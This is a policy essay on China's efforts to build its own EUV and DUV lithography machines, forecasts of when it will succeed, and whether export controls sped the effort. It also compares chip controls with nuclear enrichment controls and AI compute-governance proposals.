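Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, partly from components of older ASML machines, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

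The prototype lags mainly because its builders have struggled to obtain optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

An EUV light source, a prototype and a production machine are different achievements. A source only makes light of the right wavelength. A prototype also has to gather that light, direct it with mirrors from a patterned mask to the wafer, and move the wafer precisely enough to print one layer on top of another. A production machine has to do this quickly and reliably for months, at a cost that chipmakers will pay. ASML needed 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to volume chip production, and Nikon and Canon gave up before reaching that stage.

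Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed an EUV light source in October 2026 and claims that 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), the source produces just over 15 watts and can run for 100 hours without stopping, whereas ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's present production sources at about 600 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, judged the system to be three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

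A weaker light source takes longer to make each exposure. If printing time rose in inverse proportion to power, a scanner that handles 220 wafers an hour with a 600-watt source would handle five or six with 15 watts. The real number would be somewhat higher, because the scanner spends part of its time moving the wafer. At five or six wafers an hour, a scanner running all year and printing a dozen layers on each wafer would finish about 4,000 wafers, so Huawei's target of 133,000 would take 33 scanners. A 15-watt source could therefore be enough for a first EUV chip, but using it for mass production would be very expensive.

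Other Chinese teams report more power. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a source that uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser. ASML considered that approach and chose a more complex one with higher output, according to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*. TechInsights notes that a scanner with a discharge source went to the research centre imec in 2011. It also objects to press reports that call the Chinese light source an EUV tool.

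South Korean specialists were also sceptical of Langdao Silex's announcement. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, said such news might be meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects in China have to show results and that publicity helps them raise money. Both motives give companies a reason to announce progress early, though they don't show that the reported figures are false.

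ASML is also still improving its machines. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) reports that the company expects each EUV scanner to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. The Chinese government does not need to match that speed to have its own chips, but they would become relatively more expensive each time ASML's machines got faster.

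### Dating China by ASML's calendar

Low and colleagues made the most careful public forecast, using ASML's history as a base rate, or starting estimate. They forecast two events, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

They measured ASML's progress in two ways. One was to count the years the world industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and add them to the year China started. The other was to find the old ASML machine most like China's best current one, and add the years ASML then took to reach the goal. Each row of the table gives one end of a range.

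| Goal | What the world industry or ASML did | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | Founding of SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7 nm-capable model (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
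| 7 nm with immersion DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | American consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm with EUV | American consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Huawei's equipment drive, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
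| 5 nm with EUV | ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Low and colleagues use these ranges to set starting estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, both open to adjustment. They say that any forecast that falls in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

The forecast ranges understate the uncertainty. They reflect doubt about which Chinese year to match with which ASML year, but every row uses the same pace of development because only ASML has ever made EUV machines commercially. For immersion machines, the calculation leaves out Nikon because ASML held 98.7 percent of the market in 2024. One company's success cannot show how much development times vary, and the calculation excludes the failures of Nikon and Canon.

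ASML's pace may also reflect its customers' schedule as much as the difficulty of the work. It had a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, but TSMC did not begin 7 nm production until 2018. EUV progressed slowly partly because older methods kept improving. Chinese factories would use a domestic machine for 7 nm chips as soon as one worked, so a forecast based on ASML's pace could be too late.

China's own record offers a rough check. ASML's 2007 machines, which Low and colleagues match with Yuliangsheng's prototype, came 19 years after the first DUV research machine and 16 years after ASML's first DUV product. Adding those gaps to SMEE's two starting dates gives a range of 2021 to 2027 for a similar Chinese machine. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's in 2025, so over two decades China has moved at roughly ASML's pace. This is only one case, and it depends on Low and colleagues' judgment that the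 machines are similar.

### What each forecast counts

Many of the other forecasts seem to contradict this one until one checks what each is predicting.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, as told to Reuters | 2025 | No date given | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | 2025 | No date given | Working chips by 2030 |
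| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production, mid-2030s | Large-scale 5 nm production, late 2030s |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | September 2026 | High-volume production of the machines, 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |

Patel's EUV date is compatible with forecasts of the late 2030s, because a Chinese machine could be pre-commercial in 2030 and still be ten years from volume production, as ASML's was in 2009. The forecasts conflict more clearly on immersion DUV. A fully Chinese machine in 2030 would need a domestic supplier for every part that now comes from Japan, although it might not have to make 7 nm chips.

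UBS's dates for immersion DUV also look much earlier than those of Low and colleagues. But TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes a forecast about making the machines, and a factory could install many of them for 28 nm chips years before using them for 7 nm processors. UBS relied heavily on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for lasers and light sources. It compared China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004. ASML's customers began volume production with EUV 15 years later, and the same gap would put China's at about 2041.

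ASML's estimates have been vaguer. In 2024 its chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but China could take more or less time than that to catch up, depending on how fast it moves. In April 2025 the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. ASML has an interest in these estimates because it wants governments to let it sell in China and investors to believe that its monopoly is safe. Zeiss, whose mirrors China has most trouble replacing, also expects a gap of 10 to 15 years, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

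Forecasts on prediction platforms depend even more on exact wording. Metaculus, a website where users estimate the chances of future events, has a question on when China will manufacture EUV equipment domestically, which requires a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". One prototype that printed a few chips in 2028 might meet that condition, perhaps a decade before China had enough machines to matter strategically. Low and colleagues have the same reservation about questions run by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and note that neither platform gives detailed reasoning. In a 2021 survey, CSET asked seven experts when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry, an even vaguer standard.

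News headlines then drop the conditions attached to forecasts. According to the headline of James's article, a viable Chinese 7 nm scanner will be finished "by 2038", the latest date in Low and colleagues' range. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) reports a professor's view that such a company could emerge within a decade (by about 2036).

### Reasons to expect it sooner

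Latecomers can avoid their predecessors' mistakes. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before changing to tin, and Chinese engineers know from published research that tin worked. Low and colleagues caution that such knowledge helps engineers avoid dead ends but doesn't make the remaining engineering easier.

China has also hired people who have done the work before. Project insiders told Reuters that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. SMIC had already benefited from hiring Liang Mong Song, who had worked at the industry's leading companies. After he joined, the yield of its 14 nm process rose from 3 percent to 95 percent in less than a year. Hiring ASML's staff will probably help less with the mirrors, because Zeiss makes them.

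The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. ASML spent a little over €6 billion developing EUV, so a lack of money is unlikely to hold China back. State support also lets Chinese companies develop components without knowing whether they will ever sell enough to recover the cost. Demand could be large too, as Low and colleagues think China might want more than 100 EUV machines a year.

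The effect of AI systems is the hardest factor to estimate. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help to write it. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But Zeiss's mirrors take months to make, and a factory has to run real wafers to find out how a scanner behaves over time. AI will probably shorten design and software work more than these steps. Low and colleagues call AI's effect a large source of uncertainty and leave its size open.

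### Reasons to expect it later

ASML's main suppliers, such as Zeiss and TRUMPF, already led the world in their fields, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories and have never had commercial customers. A delay in any one part holds up the whole machine. This is true of immersion DUV as well, as Aishengna's shortage of Japanese components shows.

A toolmaker also needs chipmakers to try out its early machines, and ASML had TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's products whenever they could get them. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* that no manufacturer "has ever dared to activate" a Chinese scanner in its factory. SMIC and CXMT are also younger and less experienced than ASML's early customers, so they may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a fault in a wafer. If their yields are already low,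 they also have fewer good wafers to learn from.

Chinese officials have tried to create the demand that the country's new scanners lack. Since the end of 2025, companies adding factory capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers. This rule may not guarantee buyers for the new scanners, as Tom's Hardware thinks it does, because a chipmaker could meet the quota with Chinese etching and deposition machines and keep buying scanners from ASML. Fear of losing ASML's products and service is probably a stronger motive to buy Chinese scanners, and the pending MATCH Act adds to that fear.

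For immersion DUV, these considerations seem to favour a somewhat earlier date than the base rate suggests, because the machines are already reaching customers who now have reasons to make them work. In 2026 a group of Chinese academics and executives proposed national goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, including stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line using only domestic equipment. If China met those goals, 7 nm production at scale could follow in the early 2030s.

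There is less reason to revise the forecast date for EUV. The prototype still depends on foreign parts and lacks adequate mirrors, and no Chinese factory has begun the joint testing that took ASML and its customers years. China could plausibly make a working chip between 2028 and 2030, but to reach volume output before the late 2030s it would have to move faster than ASML did at the stage where ASML's rivals failed.

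### Whether controls caused the effort

Critics of export controls argue that they drove China to build the machines it could no longer buy. The dates partly support this. Reuters traces the EUV project to a six-year government initiative, and the drive to recruit experts from abroad began in 2019, the year of the Dutch refusal. Huawei began supporting equipment makers after the United States cut it off from TSMC in September 2020. SiCarrier, the parent of Yuliangsheng, followed in 2021, and Aishengna in 2023.

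CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* examines a technical roadmap that the Chinese government published in September 2015. The roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and Chinese EUV machines before 2030. It also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, a goal they missed by a wide margin. Immersion production began in 2026, at least a year late, and the EUV target looks reachable only if a single prototype counts as meeting it. The controls have therefore not put China ahead of the schedule it set before they existed, although it might have fallen further behind without them.

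CSIS also points to industries where China advanced quickly without controls, such as solar cells, where it now leads in both the product and the equipment. It concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than how severe the restrictions are. Lithography fits this conclusion but cannot show which factor matters more, because it is both the hardest kind of chipmaking equipment and the most tightly controlled.

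CSIS's strongest evidence came from sales and research figures. Eight large Chinese toolmakers had increased their research spending very fast since 2015, but the growth slowed slightly after 2021, just as the controls became broader. One explanation is that Chinese companies were already growing about as fast as they could. Another is that chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines and had less need for domestic ones.

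Later figures are less favourable to CSIS's case. According to China's semiconductor industry association, Chinese equipment made up 35 percent of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent in 2022, when the broad American controls began. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its total for 2020. The association may have used a different method from CSIS, which found a share of 9.6 percent in 2023. Still, such a steep rise after 2022 suggests that the controls, or the fear of more, made Chinese chipmakers much more willing to buy Chinese equipment.

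Fear of controls pushed Chinese industry to replace American technology even before the controls arrived. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology, though no significant American controls applied to it then. Half of YMTC's factory equipment came from American suppliers before 2022, and TrendForce reports that the company is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. CSIS accepts that controls strengthened the desire for domestic equipment but argues that this desire is not enough to produce it. It notes that the rules of 2022 and 2023 also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts who had been helping them.

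The added demand has helped Chinese lithography less than other equipment. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 percent of etching and deposition equipment in 2025 but only 18 percent of lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. Even so, SMEE spent two decades with state support and hardly any restrictions on its field without selling an advanced scanner, while Yuliangsheng had a 28 nm prototype on trial about three years after its founding. Some of the difference comes from the experienced people and foreign technology available to the newer company. But Huawei had no other way to get advanced chips, which gave it a reason to organise the work that SMEE's customers never had. The controls probably sped up China's development of lithography machines.

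Even if the controls sped up China's work on its own EUV machine, they would not be counterproductive. Without them, Chinese chipmakers could have been buying and using ASML's EUV scanners since 2019, whether or not a Chinese version existed. If the controls brought a Chinese machine forward from 2045 to 2038, for example, China would still have gone nearly twenty years without making EUV chips it could otherwise have made. Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

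## Where the two records match and where they part

The ban on selling EUV machines to China was seven years old in December 2026. The secrecy agreement on centrifuges reached the same age in 1968, when the Soviet Union was the only country outside it that enriched uranium in centrifuges on an industrial scale. By 1978, Pakistan had working centrifuges. Controls on lithography could fail similarly, but chips differ from enriched uranium in several ways that affect how long a control lasts.

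### Six routes in one table

Each row shows the control that the country using the route had to get around. The list lag is the time between engineers knowing that the route worked and an export control list naming equipment for it.

| Route | Control | First output | Volume output | List lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge (Pakistan) | Secrecy agreement of 1961 | 1978 | About 1984, if an American forecast was right | 18 years |
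| Electromagnetic separation (Iraq) | General line in the trigger list of 1974 | 1987 | Never | 49 years |
| Laser enrichment (United States) | None at home; first listed in 1994 | Mid-1970s, in laboratories | Not yet; planned for 2030 | About 20 years |
| Multipatterning (China) | EUV refusal of 2019 | 2022 | Possibly 2025 for one training run; not yet by share of output | About 5 years |
| Nanoimprint (China) | American listing, before 2023 | Not yet for AI processors | Not yet | None |
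| China's own EUV machine | EUV refusal of 2019 | Not yet | Not yet | None |

Regulators have been much quicker to list lithography equipment than enrichment equipment, partly because they already had lists to add to. But China reached first output faster, in three years, compared with 17 for Pakistan and 13 for Iraq. TSMC was already using multipatterning commercially when the Dutch refused the EUV licence, and Chinese factories could still buy the machines it required. Pakistan and Iraq had to build equipment that nobody would sell them complete.

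Of the three enrichment methods, only the centrifuge reached large-scale production despite controls. War ended Iraq's programme, and low uranium prices kept laser enrichment out of production. A control can therefore stay effective even when another method works, as long as that method is too expensive or too badly run to produce much.

*The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, from the Stimson Center, argues that governments made chokepoints a basis for policy without testing the idea, and that few people outside policy circles think chokepoints last long. The table is a partial test, though six cases are too few for averages and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

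### What writers compare chips with

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work usually say the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful, since finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson.

Sastry and colleagues offer the most exact version of the comparison. Miners and processors turn ore into uranium that a plant can enrich, and chipmakers turn raw materials into chips that a developer can use to train a model. On this view, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge because both do the processing, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. A lithography machine would then correspond to the machine tools that make centrifuge parts.

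Nuclear controls were weakest for dual-use equipment because so many companies made it. Sastry and colleagues cite 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Only one company makes EUV machines, so the lithography ban applies to a single seller, although it acts further back in the supply chain than most nuclear controls did.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They reason that both are hard to make, and that the amount of computing largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of uranium influences a weapon's yield. They report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can track them. Under their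 proposal, sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and inspectors would verify the scrapping of old ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controls to keep AI chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Between great powers, its strategy is deterrence, because each side would be expected to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The paper's argument therefore supports tracking chips more than denying China lithography machines.

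Others use the comparison more loosely. In January 2026, as the United States moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In Sastry and colleagues' version, selling the chips would be closer to selling centrifuges.

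### A fixed quantity and a moving frontier

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs a certain quantity of material, and the quantity stays the same while it works. The time it takes is simple to write down:

years needed = quantity required ÷ output per year

If an enrichment plant is half as productive, the government waits twice as long but still gets its weapon, so Iraq could sensibly choose an enrichment method that every fuel company had rejected.

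A country that enriches uranium inefficiently can still build a bomb, though later, but a country that makes AI chips inefficiently may never gain a competitive share of the world's computing, because its rivals add computing power every year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei could double its output over those two years and still fall that far behind if Nvidia's grew nearly fivefold.

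The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made the main argument against this reassurance in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She separates the aim of limiting who can build the most advanced systems of the day from that of preventing people from getting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. The cost of building the best system keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given system falls quickly once somebody has built it.

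One control can succeed at the first aim and fail at the second. Suppose a new capability takes 100,000 chips to train, a rival can never gather more than 10,000, and the leading developers double the size of their training runs every year. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for the original capability by two-thirds each year, the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites.

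| Year | Chips needed for the original capability | Chips in the leading run | Rival's chips as a share of the leading run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 33,300 | 200,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 11,100 | 400,000 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,700 | 800,000 | 1.25% |

By year 3 the rival can train models with the capability the control was meant to withhold, but it is much further behind the frontier than it was at the start.

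Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a weapon kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She says that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report that more computing gives better results, but that correlation doesn't mean a given result will always need as much computing.

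She thinks chip controls are useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement but more realistic as a way to limit how many groups can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The EUV ban has that second purpose, so her argument weakens the plan for rogue actors more than it weakens the ban. Even for misuse, she accepts limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability because the delay gives society time to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

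AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a nuclear weapon's value is binary, because even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A chip control is therefore useful even if it leaves a rival with a few percent of the world's computing, while a nuclear control has mostly failed if the rival gets one bomb. But the article points out that a state has less reason to collect the best chips if freely available models, slightly behind the leaders, are good enough for most business and military work. If they are, being behind the frontier hurts China less than the table suggests.

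AI also differs from uranium in that a trained model can be copied. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the training and most of the chips, whereas a bomb design is of little use without the material. American controls have therefore extended from chips to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that a January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government rescinded the rule but kept the legal authority, and in June 2026 used that authority to require a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

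### Substitutes that are simpler, and substitutes that are not

Centrifuge plants were smaller than diffusion plants, used far less power and were easier to hide. Controls on enrichment had to fail eventually because centrifuges were better than the method they replaced.

No substitute for EUV has that advantage so far. Multipatterning takes more machine time and lowers yields, and electron beams are too slow for volume production. Most forecasts put volume use of a Chinese EUV machine in the late 2030s.

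The centrifuge did not look simpler at first, however. Early performance was a poor guide to the future of both the centrifuge and EUV. General Groves gave up on the centrifuge in 1944, but sixteen years later the Dutch were separating uranium with it. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV.

Nanoimprint is lithography's closest parallel to the neglected centrifuge. Canon's machine is far cheaper than an EUV scanner and uses far less power. But Groves dropped the centrifuge during a wartime rush when he had other methods to choose from, and few people worked on it for years afterwards. Canon has been developing nanoimprint for well over a decade, and its customers would save a great deal of money if it worked. They say the stamps last about as long as they did a decade ago. A breakthrough is possible, but stamp life has already had the sustained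 attention that the centrifuge lacked in the 1940s.

Kemp's conclusion that the basic centrifuge is within reach of nearly all states depends on its technical requirements having stayed the same since the 1960s while ordinary engineering improved. The requirements for printing a 7 nm chip are also the same as they were in 2018, so Chinese toolmakers get closer to meeting them every year, though they are not necessarily catching up with TSMC, which has moved on to 2 nm.

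### A treaty on one side and a few allies on the other

By the 1990s the nuclear suppliers were enforcing a bargain that most of the world had accepted. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and in return they could buy nuclear technology for peaceful uses, so a government that cheated was breaking its own promise.

China has made no promise to stay out of advanced chipmaking. The controls depend on decisions by the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and a few other governments. CSIS (2025) lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints, so the United States cannot make the controls work alone.

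The Soviet Union, America's main rival, helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1977 it wanted the meetings to continue. Both superpowers gained if fewer countries had the bomb. Chip controls, by contrast, target America's main rival. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the fate of earlier nuclear plans also depended on whether the rivals shared an interest. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

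CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War committee, is a closer precedent for chip controls than the nuclear suppliers are. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) finds that CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. It also finds that the Soviet Union still got key technologies.

A small group also has advantages. The Dutch government could refuse a licence in 2019 without waiting for a consensus, whereas France's objections helped keep the nuclear suppliers from meeting for over thirteen years. Iraq ran a secret programme for a decade despite having signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1961 centrifuge agreement had only four members and no written text, yet it kept industrial enrichment within a handful of countries until the mid-1970s.

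*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty for chips as well, a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries that accepted verifiable rules on safe and secure use could buy large numbers of advanced chips. This would give buyers a reason to comply, which the present controls mostly lack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that such institutions could take a long time to build, since the nuclear ones took decades and still have gaps.

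Chips would also be harder for inspectors to track than nuclear material, which border guards can detect by its radiation. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity in 2024. But nobody can smuggle a 180-tonne lithography scanner through customs and then run it without its maker's help.

### Who pays for progress

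A secret weapons programme has no customers, so its government pays for every improvement, while chip companies sell worldwide and spend part of their revenue on developing the next generation. Camba argues that this makes American chip controls more durable than China's restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. When China cuts off rare earths, prices rise, and the higher prices fund new mines and refineries elsewhere. After a dispute in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and built its own capacity. With chips, the product that China lacks keeps changing. Camba cites figures showing that the performance of leading American AI systems doubles about every nine months.

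His argument requires Chinese customers to keep buying. He counts the American decision to allow H200 sales as a strength of the policy, because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and brings its makers revenue. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* warns that, because Huawei's output is so small, access to H200s could increase China's ability to build and run large models. Both effects are likely, and which matters more depends on whether Washington cares more about China's AI systems over the next few years or its chip industry over the next twenty. The sales clearly help the lithography ban in one way, because SMIC learns by making chips and every H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order SMIC doesn't get.

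Withholding products from China reverses the effect. The EUV refusal cost ASML little, but China still provides about a fifth of its revenue, mostly from older machines. Money that Chinese factories cannot spend abroad also goes to Chinese toolmakers, which helps explain why Naura's revenue more than quadrupled in about five years.

Enrichment has a commercial version of Camba's mechanism. Cheap enrichment from Urenco and Russia discourages new fuel companies, but not governments that want weapons. China's chip programme resembles both a commercial venture and a weapons programme. The state will cover losses that no company could bear, as governments do for weapons, but Huawei's processors still have to train models that can compete with American ones.

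### What the nuclear repairs suggest for chips

The nuclear suppliers' dual-use list of 1992 covered ordinary industrial goods that Pakistan and Iraq had bought freely. For lithography, the most useful items to list would be those that several routes need. Multipatterning and self-assembly both depend on immersion scanners. An EUV machine needs mirrors like those Zeiss makes whether its light comes from tin droplets or a particle accelerator, and an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory however the factory prints it. A control on any of these would still work if a chipmaker changed its method. Nanoimprint and electron-beam tools share little with the scanners, so they need their own entries, which the American list already includes.

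The suppliers also agreed, among other procedures, to meet at least once a year and to give notice of every refused licence. Stewart describes members complaining by 1994 that the notices arrived slowly, and moving to a computerised system. The chip allies have no comparable body, which helps explain why their 2023 rules set different limits on alignment accuracy and left Chinese buyers time to stock up.

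Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year, because a threshold can become too strict as well as too loose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its list in 1978 and then did not revise it for over a decade. The United States has changed its chip rules much more often, but partly to suit trade talks. According to Camba, it extended them to foreign affiliates of restricted companies in September 2025 and soon agreed to suspend the extension for a year.

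The American end-use rule of 2022 resembles the catch-all rules on nuclear exports. According to Kemp, those rules work only if officials know about a programme and enough governments agree on its purpose. The first condition is easier to meet for chips. The Soviet Union hid a centrifuge plant for 34 years, but a chip factory is a very large building that foreign engineers visit, and its products end up in phones that anyone can buy and take apart. Agreement is harder, because making advanced chips breaks no treaty and the allies don't all see China's chip industry as equally threatening.

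Safeguards let suppliers sell sensitive equipment on condition that inspectors can check its use. Acton explains that safeguards rely on uranium-235 being neither created nor destroyed outside a reactor. The amount entering an enrichment plant must therefore equal the amount in its product and waste, and a shortfall suggests theft or diversion. Inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to cheat, but the threat of early exposure deters cheating.

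That kind of accounting does not suit chips. An inspector can count them, but the count would be the same if a company had spent the month before the visit using them to train a forbidden model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each new AI chip from the factory to an approved data centre, with a presumption against transfers outside the system. Any factory that inspectors cannot track would have to halt production. The paper concedes that factory controls would weaken if the agreement had to cover ever smaller amounts of computing, while chip tracking would remain effective.

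Inspections might work better for immersion scanners. A Chinese factory could buy one for 28 nm car chips on condition that inspectors could examine its wafers, where 7 nm circuits would be hard to disguise. If the factory refused, ASML could stop servicing the machine, a sanction that nuclear inspectors never had. The Dutch government might find this easier to accept than a countrywide ban. But China would have to admit the inspectors, and it would have little reason to once its own scanners were good enough.

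### What breadth costs

Each of these fixes covers more routes by restricting more trade. In Khan's figures, a limit at 5 nm put no Chinese equipment purchases at stake, while one at 45 nm put $9.6 billion at stake. The broader limit would have hurt China far more, but Dutch and Japanese companies would also have had to give up sales of machines that mostly make ordinary chips.

British officials faced the same dilemma over dual-use exports in 1979. In *H200*, Lewis gives an example from the 1980s, when the United States tightened its controls after imported machine tools helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. He counts this response among the cases in which heavy-handed rules backfired, usually because officials underestimated the damage to American industry and other countries' ability to make substitutes.

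The nuclear suppliers could adopt broad rules because few of their companies depended on sales to Pakistan or Iraq. Chinese factories, by contrast, have been among the largest customers of the companies whose governments have to enforce the chip controls. A rule covering every route to an advanced chip would be the hardest for Chinese engineers to get round, but it would also give the Netherlands and Japan the strongest reason to stop enforcing it.
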